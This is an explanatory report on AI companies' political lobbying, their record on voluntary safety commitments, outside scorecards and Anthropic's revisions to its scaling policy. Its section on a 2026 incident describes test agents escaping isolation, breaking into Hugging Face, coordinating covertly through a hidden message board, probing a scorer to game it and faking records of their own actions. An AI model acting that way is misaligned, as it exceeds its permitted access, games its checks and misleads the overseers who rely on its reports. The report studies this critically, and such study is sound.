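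The restriction achieves less than it appears to, because a donation for education can free up other money for elections. Suppose a group has $60 million and plans to spend $20 million on public education and the rest on elections. If a donor then gives it $20 million for education only, the group can move its original education money into elections without breaking any promise. Public First Action doesn't have to publish its donors, so whether it did this is unknown. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) listed Anthropic as the only donor the group had disclosed. CNBC reported that staff at OpenAI, Google and X had also donated, according to the group's head, Brad Carson.

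Anthropic does better than OpenAI in two ways. It gives money to support the kind of laws it publicly asks for, and it announced its own gifts. But it is no more transparent about where the network's election money comes from. The match between its words and its spending also doesn't prove that its motives are pure, since new rules may cost less for a company that already employs large safety teams than for its rivals.

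The two networks also disagree less than their advertising implies. Leading the Future wants a federal law that overrides state laws, and Carson told CNBC that overriding them would be natural if Congress first passed comprehensive rules. The networks mostly dispute how much Congress must put in place before it overrides the states.

Evidence about the larger companies is thinner. A Meta-backed PAC spent more than $1.2 million on state-level races in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, OpenAI and others together spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to Quartz, which cites figures from the nonprofit Issue One. US lobbying reports list the subjects a company raised but not which side it took, so the $50 million total can't show that Google or Microsoft contradicted itself.

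Nemitz describes an investigation by several newsrooms, which found that Microsoft and the trade group DigitalEurope had successfully lobbied for a clause in EU law that keeps the environmental data of individual data centres confidential. The final wording differed from the industry's request by only a couple of words. In the Netherlands, Microsoft and Google then submitted blank forms or gave no data about their centres' energy use, citing business confidentiality.

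### The 2026 midterms

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher told the companies behind the money, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also cautioned against reading the result as a simple victory for industry money.

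After that the networks grew wary. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. That month Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future entered three competitive races in November and lost them all. One was the South Carolina Senate race, where it had spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

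Party may have mattered more than AI spending in these races, so the defeats don't show that AI money is useless or that voters endorsed Anthropic's side. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and Gage counts more than 40 House seats taken from Republicans. The Democrats Public First backed won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, which fits that explanation. Local votes on data centres, which involved no party labels, are better evidence of what people thought about the industry. Voters went against the industry in 40 of those 41 votes.

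Public opposition to AI gives OpenAI a selfish reason to want regulation. Lehane told Bordelon that a government role gives the public confidence in the technology, and OpenAI hopes that fairly strong state laws will slow or reverse the opposition. That hope may well be sincere, but it also means that OpenAI's support for regulation could weaken if the public calmed down.

### Doublespeak and nihilism

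Nemitz, a former director at the European Commission, argues that OpenAI's industrial policy paper of April 2026 is reputation management by a company that fights binding rules wherever they would matter. His best evidence is that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill whose audits and incident reports closely resembled what its own paper later proposed. The EU code also counts against OpenAI, though only as one of five companies. The confidentiality clause doesn't count against OpenAI, because it reflects what Microsoft wanted, and the two companies' partnership doesn't mean they lobby as one.

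OpenAI's position on data centres is less secretive than Microsoft's, but companies could still withhold data under it. Nemitz complained that the April paper did not address transparency. In June OpenAI said it supported disclosure rules for water and electricity, with exceptions for security, trade secrets and "commercial sensitivities". The EU now withholds the data on the same ground of commercial confidentiality. Anyone drafting such a rule would need to ask OpenAI which figures it would agree to publish.

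In an essay published on 27 April, Nemitz wrote that OpenAI had "systematically opposed binding AI safety legislation" and should begin by reversing that opposition. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 within about three weeks. His description fits 2024 and 2025 much better than it fits the rest of 2026.

He also suspects that the rules OpenAI does favour would form a "regulatory moat", because only rich companies could afford to obey them. The Next Web makes the same argument about the company's September proposals, noting that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on the list. This is plausible for some regulations, depending on whom they cover. SB 53's main duties, for example, apply only to the largest developers, so they put no burden on start-ups. The theory is also too convenient if critics apply it to every bill, because OpenAI then looks cynical whether it supports or opposes one.

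According to Goldman, Anton Leicht called the economic proposals in the same paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" because he thought they would fail unless the industry lobbied for them.

This criticism has held up better than Nemitz's. In its June agenda, OpenAI names three state laws on safety and describes what a federal law should contain. On the economic transition, it says it is committed to working on an agenda that "contemplates" portable benefits, tax modernisation and public wealth funds, but it names no bill for any of them. The Brockmans' $25 million, which was their own money and not OpenAI's, went to a network that campaigns on AI regulation, not on wealth funds or new taxes. "Nihilism" is too strong a word for a company that endorsed mandatory audits, but OpenAI has done very little of the lobbying that Leicht said the wealth fund and new taxes would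 need.

### What insincere lobbying would look like

A company can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill, so opposing one bill is only weak evidence of insincerity. To use invented figures, suppose a sincere company would oppose 40% of the bills of the kind it says it wants, and an insincere one would oppose 80%. A reader who starts out thinking the company is 50% likely to be sincere would lower that to 33% after it opposes one bill, and to 6% after it opposes four in a row. This calculation treats each decision as independent. If the company has the same reasonable objection to all four bills, its opposition to the later ones adds almost no evidence.

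That is why a company's stated objections are worth tracking. A company that sincerely thinks a bill is too vague, or that the issue belongs in Washington, should support a version that fixes the problem, while an insincere one will find a new objection. OpenAI came closest to the insincere pattern in 2025, when it argued for federal safety rules instead of state ones, then supported blocking state rules without any federal ones in place. Anthropic did the opposite with SB 1047, when it asked for amendments, got many of them, and moved towards support.

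Timing matters because an endorsement can't help a bill that has already passed. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 while it could still fail, whereas Build American AI endorsed it after it had passed. Contradictory requests matter too. In June OpenAI praised "enforceable accountability" for developers, weeks after supporting a bill to shield them from liability. Unless its view of accountability changed completely that spring, it took at least one of those positions for some other reason.

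Employee pressure may have changed what OpenAI does without changing what its leaders believe. That distinction may not matter much to someone who wants to predict the company's behaviour. OpenAI's researchers can punish a broken promise because they are hard to replace and can see more of the company than outsiders can. Their influence lasts only while they stay, keep watching the company and disagree with it in public.

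OpenAI now wants Congress to write the approach of the three state laws into federal law and then override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's June blueprint describes the same sequence. The Illinois audits are the strictest part of those state laws. If Congress offers a bill that overrides the Illinois law and leaves out the audits, OpenAI will have to choose between the national rules it has sought since 2025 and the audits it endorsed in 2026.

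## Have companies kept the promises that outsiders can check?

According to the most thorough count so far, AI companies could show that they had kept about half of what they promised the White House in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic did much better, and Apple did far worse. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, because outsiders can usually check only what a company has published. In a rare exception in August 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers read internal records of a hack that its AI agents had carried out, but OpenAI still set the dates they could look at and could remove material from their report.

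### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI did not sign. The companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

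In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each of the 16 companies, making 480 judgements. They used only what each company had published by 31 December 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 363. They disagreed on the other 117, almost a quarter, partly because the promises were worded so vaguely, and the whole team settled those by discussion.

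The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence.

| Commitment (points available) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities (3) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks (4) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 53% |
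| Protecting model weights (3) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws (2) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 34% |
| Marking AI-made images and sound (4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models (7) | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society (4) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 55% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges (3) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 35% |
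| Total (30) | 25 | 24 | 23 | 22 | 20 | 53% |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their summary, with 11 companies at zero, but 23% in their detailed results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which gets zero in the summary and full marks in the detailed results. Either average is the lowest of the eight commitments.

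The 92% score for marking AI-made images and sound is inflated, because companies that made no such models automatically received all four points. Apple, which does make such models, received none of those points and earned four in the whole study.

### How a vague promise becomes four questions

The seventh commitment is an example of how much the researchers had to decide for themselves what to check. In it, companies "commit generally" to giving power to their trust and safety teams, furthering research on AI safety, improving privacy, keeping children safe, and managing AI's risks before they cause harm. Wang and colleagues turned each of the first four into a question. They wrote no separate question for managing AI's risks, which probably any company could claim to be doing.

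To pass on trust and safety, the researchers required a company to name a team responsible for it and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, passed. Their documents described safety checks before a model's launch and teams with the power to block malicious users. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft failed because their documents did not show that they met this standard, though they may well have had strong teams.

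The commitment to protect children was harder to judge. Meta passed because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. A stricter scorer could have failed Meta, and the commitment isn't specific enough to settle which score is right.

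A company could also earn points without changing anything. All 16 companies published information about what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. The 53% therefore doesn't measure how much the commitments achieved. To find that out, we would need to know what each company would have done if it hadn't signed, and the researchers recommend that companies report this after making a promise.

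### What a zero means

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly on them.

Suppose one company does 27 of the 30 things and documents 15 of them, while another does 20 and documents them all. The first scores 50% and the second 67%. Companies can also have good reason to say little about security, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. But for each security question, at least one company published enough to satisfy it, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the others could probably say more without taking risks.

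Scores can also be too high. OpenAI and Anthropic got full marks for testing because they described tests covering every danger the commitment lists, but readers can't tell from the descriptions whether the tests were any good. The researchers did reject some claims that, even if true, didn't meet the commitment. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the promise was to share information that isn't already public. Salesforce, which sells business software, cited its rewards for people who find security flaws but didn't say that they covered its AI.

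Anthropic has a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about it. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same. The page makes broken promises easier to spot, but it also makes it easier for anyone scoring the company to award it points.

### Newer scorecards

The White House evidence is now two years old. The best source of more recent grades is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts used this evidence to grade the companies by area from A to F, each weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and FLI averaged the grades.

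Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The panel graded most harshly on existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed people. No company got better than a D+ in that category.

A separate project, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, including the data and energy that go into a model, its risks, and how people use it after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta lost 29, about half its score.

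The fall is partly due to a harder test, because the researchers changed the questions and demanded more useful answers. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, says that 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, and 30% did in 2025. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published how much energy and computing it used to train its model, but it stopped in 2025.

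| Company | White House study (evidence to 2024) | Transparency Index (2025) | AI Safety Index (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1st of 16 | 7th of 13 | 2nd of 9 |
| Anthropic | 2nd | 4th | 1st |
| Google | 3rd | 5th | 3rd |
| Microsoft | 4th | Not covered | Not covered |
| Meta | Joint 5th | 9th | 4th |
| IBM | 7th | 1st | Not covered |
| xAI | Did not sign | Joint last | 7th |

IBM's positions in the two rankings differ because the rankings measure different things. The Transparency Index gave IBM 95 out of 100, the highest score in the project's history, for disclosing almost everything on its list, including six things no other company disclosed. But Wang and colleagues gave IBM no points for testing, for protecting model weights or for rewarding people who report flaws. A customer who wants to know what went into a model has good reason to prefer IBM, but the Transparency Index score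 is little evidence of whether IBM looks for dangerous abilities.

OpenAI's position varies for a similar reason. It documents its safety tests well, which counts in the White House study, but it doesn't disclose basic facts that count in the Transparency Index, such as the size and architecture of its models. FLI's panel also considered companies' political conduct and told OpenAI to align its policy positions with its stated safety commitments. Meta's results differ partly because the Transparency Index scored it in 2025, before it published a more detailed safety framework that helped it rise from sixth to fourth in FLI's ranking.

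Microsoft appears in neither of the newer scorecards. FLI chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are, so it can leave out a company that sells AI to a huge number of customers. For Microsoft, the two-year-old White House score is still the fullest of these assessments.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed another set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to develop safety frameworks for severe risks. Outsiders can easily check at least part of this promise by looking for a published framework. By mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published one. Z.ai, a Chinese company that signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, had not.

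Judging whether a framework is any good takes more work. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates these documents, asks whether a company looks for risks systematically, sets measurable limits, says what it will do when a model reaches them, and makes someone responsible. FLI's panel graded frameworks on the same four points and gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The panel complained that nothing in xAI's procedures connects a breached limit to a decision about releasing the model. So xAI has kept its promise to write a framework, but without committing itself to much. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that four of the better-rated companies have since weakened pledges to pause development.

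These scorecards overlap, so when two of them agree about a company, they may be repeating the same evidence. FLI used SaferAI's questions and some of its evidence, and took a list of companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that was last up to date in September 2025. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the Transparency Index, which two of them also work on.

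### The Hugging Face break-in

A company's published documents can look fine while something is going badly wrong inside it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that should have had no internet access. The AI agents in the test got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The White House commitments ask for tests of this kind, so a scorer would have given OpenAI credit for running this one.

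OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. According to Zahn, OpenAI first said that the models had picked out Hugging Face as a possible source of material they needed to complete the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised OpenAI's explanation more bluntly, saying that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions.

Five weeks later OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. On the same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published their own 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

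METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found much more than a theft. It counted about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation but had found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had first told the public about this message board on 5 August, two weeks after its original announcement.

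METR also came to a different view of the motive. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Within hours they had found another way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their method. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some of them also practised faking records of their own actions, and METR found small faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

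None of this shows that OpenAI lied in July. It went public two days after noticing suspicious activity, while it was still investigating, and early accounts of complicated events are often incomplete. But anyone who read only the July account would have missed the most worrying part of the incident, that hundreds of agents had organised themselves.

### What OpenAI disclosed about itself

OpenAI disclosed the most damaging facts about its own conduct in its technical report. According to the report, agents were already leaving one another messages in May, and around 26 May an internal team saw them do this and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later agents had taken over an internal software service and overloaded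 it until it failed. OpenAI took the service offline, added protections and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the activity that led to the break-in began the next day.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of the message board, although other staff had seen it weeks before. If one of those leaders had told the public at the time that the tests were under control, they could have sincerely believed it and been wrong.

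Companies rarely gain by admitting that they missed warnings, so this part of the report is more credible than OpenAI's praise for its own plans. But OpenAI may have missed other warnings that it didn't disclose, and nobody outside the company has published a check.

A scorecard also can't reveal much about events inside a company. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about a week after OpenAI's team had seen agents on the internet without permission. The panel then ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and work with outside testers. That was a fair reading of the public evidence, which contained nothing about the message board.

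### What METR could and could not see

OpenAI gave METR access and set the limits on it. The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July and seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR found that it had, since the designers estimated that about 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the required way. The question is reasonable, but it also suits OpenAI, because the answer shifts some attention from the company to the people who wrote the test.

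Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was two days and about 285 transcripts of agents at work. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers. This level of access suggests that OpenAI wanted more than a favourable quotation for its press release.

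Even so, a great deal remained out of view:

- METR could not investigate the events in May or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which went on after 13 July.
- It could not ask how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.
- It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs.
- It could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had also closed the model to its own researchers.

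METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication either, and the agreement did not cover checking it. OpenAI says, for instance, that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. METR thought one of the safeguards missing from the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it mentioned this only in passing and had not tested it. OpenAI also brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Their involvement is useful evidence, but it does not replace an outside investigation because they were working for OpenAI.

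Another problem was that many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often favoured the agents it was reading about, and in one case it did not explicitly state that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had.

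### How independent are the checkers?

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. Because that access was used for the investigation, it matters less than METR's need to be invited back. METR writes that its work depends on good relationships with companies. It admits that the risk of discouraging companies from allowing such investigations affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the agreement. METR states that, apart from the cuts it points out, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

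Some readers thought these terms invalidated the investigation. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". That reader praised the investigators, blamed OpenAI, and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access US air-crash investigators have. Another commenter called the investigation far too narrow, and a third pointed out that OpenAI had at least let METR come back for more data.

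The objection is overstated when applied to METR's findings. The report describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents organising an attack and faking records, so OpenAI plainly did not use its powers to make the report harmless. The complaint about scope is much stronger. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its slow response from the start, so OpenAI had little need to delete embarrassing findings about them.

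FLI doesn't depend on companies' permission in the same way, but its mission is to get companies to take the risk of catastrophe seriously, and this shapes what it measures. Two of its ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered FLI's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists widely agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably refuse to endorse that ban and still be very open about its models.

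FLI says it chose its panel for expertise and a lack of conflicts of interest. One of the seven members is Sneha Revanur, the founder and president of Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. This connection doesn't make her grades wrong, and Encode's work gives her knowledge of how companies lobby. But FLI keeps individual grades confidential, and not every member graded every area, so readers can't tell whether she graded OpenAI or, if she did, how much her grades affected its score.

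The academic scorecards have fewer obvious conflicts, although researchers in this field often move into industry. Kevin Klyman, who worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. The scores were final by then, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. The more serious weakness is that both the academics and FLI have to take companies' documents largely on trust. FLI says it cannot verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful.

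Readers can allow for these pressures by considering each checker's likely bias. METR has reason to be gentle with the companies that give it access, so its criticisms of OpenAI are stronger evidence than its thanks. FLI's praise is more informative than its low grades, because it has reason to be severe. Its panel's top rankings for Anthropic on openness and OpenAI on risk assessment are therefore probably not flattery.

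Allowing for bias doesn't help when companies refuse to take part. METR has asked companies to log incidents like the one at Hugging Face and to let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, but each company currently decides whether to agree. xAI answered FLI's survey for every previous edition of the index but did not reply in 2026, the year its grade fell to an F.

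## What happens to a safety promise when it becomes expensive to keep?

When AI companies have found a safety promise too expensive to keep, they have more often rewritten it or let it lapse than openly broken it. Anthropic's best-known promise was to stop development if its safeguards fell behind its models, and it withdrew that promise before it ever had to stop. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team and closed the team within a year. But both companies have accepted losses they could have avoided. The largest came after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, and it is the best evidence so far that any of these companies will accept a loss on principle.

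### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the think tank GovAI, the policy was the first safety framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

The policy used "if-then" rules. Anthropic named dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and matched each to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If a model was about to gain one of these abilities before Anthropic had the matching safeguards, the company would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sums up the 2023 policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

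Many outsiders took this at face value. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, understood it to mean that if Anthropic's AI systems advanced beyond its ability to control them, the company would "stop building them".

But the 2023 version already let Anthropic loosen its rules, though only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. In 2024 the company widened the exception in a footnote, which let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct that impression.

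The promise had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic built filters that block dangerous questions and answers about biological and chemical weapons, and switched on the full ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company also admitted four small lapses from the first year, one of which was finishing a round of tests three days late.

The log also shows that on 14 May 2025, the month the ASL-3 safeguards took effect, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that went with them. The standard no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders it left out were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of users getting round its filters, and that theft by a few employees would add little to it. That may well be right, but when a company relaxes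 a standard just as it takes effect, outsiders can't tell whether the reason was better analysis or convenience.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing safeguards as its own commitments. It moved the harder ones, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, to its recommendations for the industry, and wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

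The pause survives only in an appendix about competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, sets out three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
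| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic judges for itself whether it is in any of these situations. The table also leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case the policy doesn't require a delay. An April revision added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is.

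In exchange, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals and grades its own progress on them. It calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments". So far the grades are good. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company finished an automated system for finding holes in its biological-weapons filters on 6 October, almost three months early. The next important deadline is 15 January 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October roadmap promises a policy by then on how fast AI development should go.

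Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that estimates the overall danger from its models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that danger. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument claim by claim, with a section on the limits of each main part. If the company justifies continuing largely on the grounds that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its mission.

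Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not be groups that depend entirely on AI companies' willingness to keep working with them. Since April, the trust has been able to demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

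A later change, by contrast, reduced staff access to the full reports. Until July, Anthropic promised to show them to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, while other staff still see a version with minor cuts. The company cites secrecy and its own growth as reasons. The change matters because employees are among the few people who can tell whether the public version is misleading.

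Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. It was the fifth version of the year, and the company had published the changes each time. Anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to a promise in the policy therefore needs to note which version it comes from.

### Does it help if one company stops alone?

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In June 2026 it made the same case against an immediate pause, as Quartz (2026) reported. It said a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop together and check on one another, which is hard because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

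This argument depends partly on how much a careful company speeds up its competitors by staying in the race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if a careful company leads the field and 6% if a careless one does. If the careful company keeps going, it has a 50% chance of leading, and the overall risk is 4%. If it pauses, its chance of leading falls to 20%, and the overall risk rises to 5.2%. Now suppose that staying in the race speeds up its competitors enough to raise the two risks by half, to 3% and 9%. The overall risk if it keeps going is then 6%, which is higher than the 5.2% if it pauses, so the company should have paused. Anthropic and its critics mostly disagree about the size of this effect, and nobody has measured it.

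Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it released version 3.0. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the future safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organisation RAND had described the strictest security level as "currently not possible".

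Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but changed their minds. They think Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. The second would have tempted the company to play down each new risk, and the old policy already gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have been so burdensome. They prefer the third. They had never thought a pause likely, so they believe the public lost less from the change than it seemed to.

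They also warn that other companies that copied Anthropic's framework may now copy the retreat without the extra reporting. They say Anthropic could have promised more that lay within its own power, such as a minimum number of safety staff, or a board vote before it releases a very capable model. And they argue that if no company can realistically stop alone, then by its own reasoning, Anthropic must push harder for laws that would stop everyone.

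The case against Anthropic is that people most needed this promise in the conditions that led the company to drop it. Anthropic had anticipated competition. It writes that it recognised in 2023 that some of the later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone, and that it hoped governments would have stepped in by then. It could have put that condition in the first sentence of the policy. Because it didn't, people who joined the company or defended it in public could reasonably believe that it would stop. Anthropic also dropped the promise before it faced the situation it fears, in which a responsible developer pauses and reckless ones take over. In version 3.4, it says that this situation "has not yet arisen".

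The promise was still worth something, because it pushed Anthropic to build safeguards it might otherwise have built later or not at all, and other companies and several legislatures borrowed from it. But Anthropic kept the part it could meet at what it calls "reasonable costs to the operation of the company" and withdrew the part that might have meant losing its position. Readers of any AI company's next promise should ask how much the company would have to give up to keep it at the worst moment, and trust the promise less the more it would have to give up.

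### Broken, revised or never binding

Anthropic changed the terms of its promise, published the new text and gave its reasons. The old text had also reserved a right to loosen the rules, although few people had noticed. Critics often say that Anthropic broke its promise, but that isn't quite accurate, because it didn't act against the terms while they were still in force.

These distinctions may seem trivial to someone who was counting on a pause, because the protection is gone either way, but they matter more for deciding what to believe next. If a company secretly breaks a policy, its description of its own conduct is false, and readers should doubt its other reports too. If it revises the policy openly, readers can still believe that the current text describes what it does, but they shouldn't expect the text to last. If it had reserved the right to change course, readers should have read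 the footnotes, but the company should also have stated that right prominently enough that they didn't need to.

Companies are sometimes accused of the first and more serious kind of failure. One watchdog's charge that OpenAI broke a framework it is legally required to follow is an example, because the framework was in force at the time.

### The new policy's first test

Anthropic's new rules were tested within nine months. Their most demanding parts apply once AI is dramatically speeding up AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, provided the speedup is probably due to automation and likely to accelerate further. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a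 year, ability measured as the product of the two grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for 81-fold growth.

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It said it had based the finding on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not reach the threshold, though the company was unsure. Both statements can be true, because the finding did not rest on current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which compared successive versions of the share filing, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

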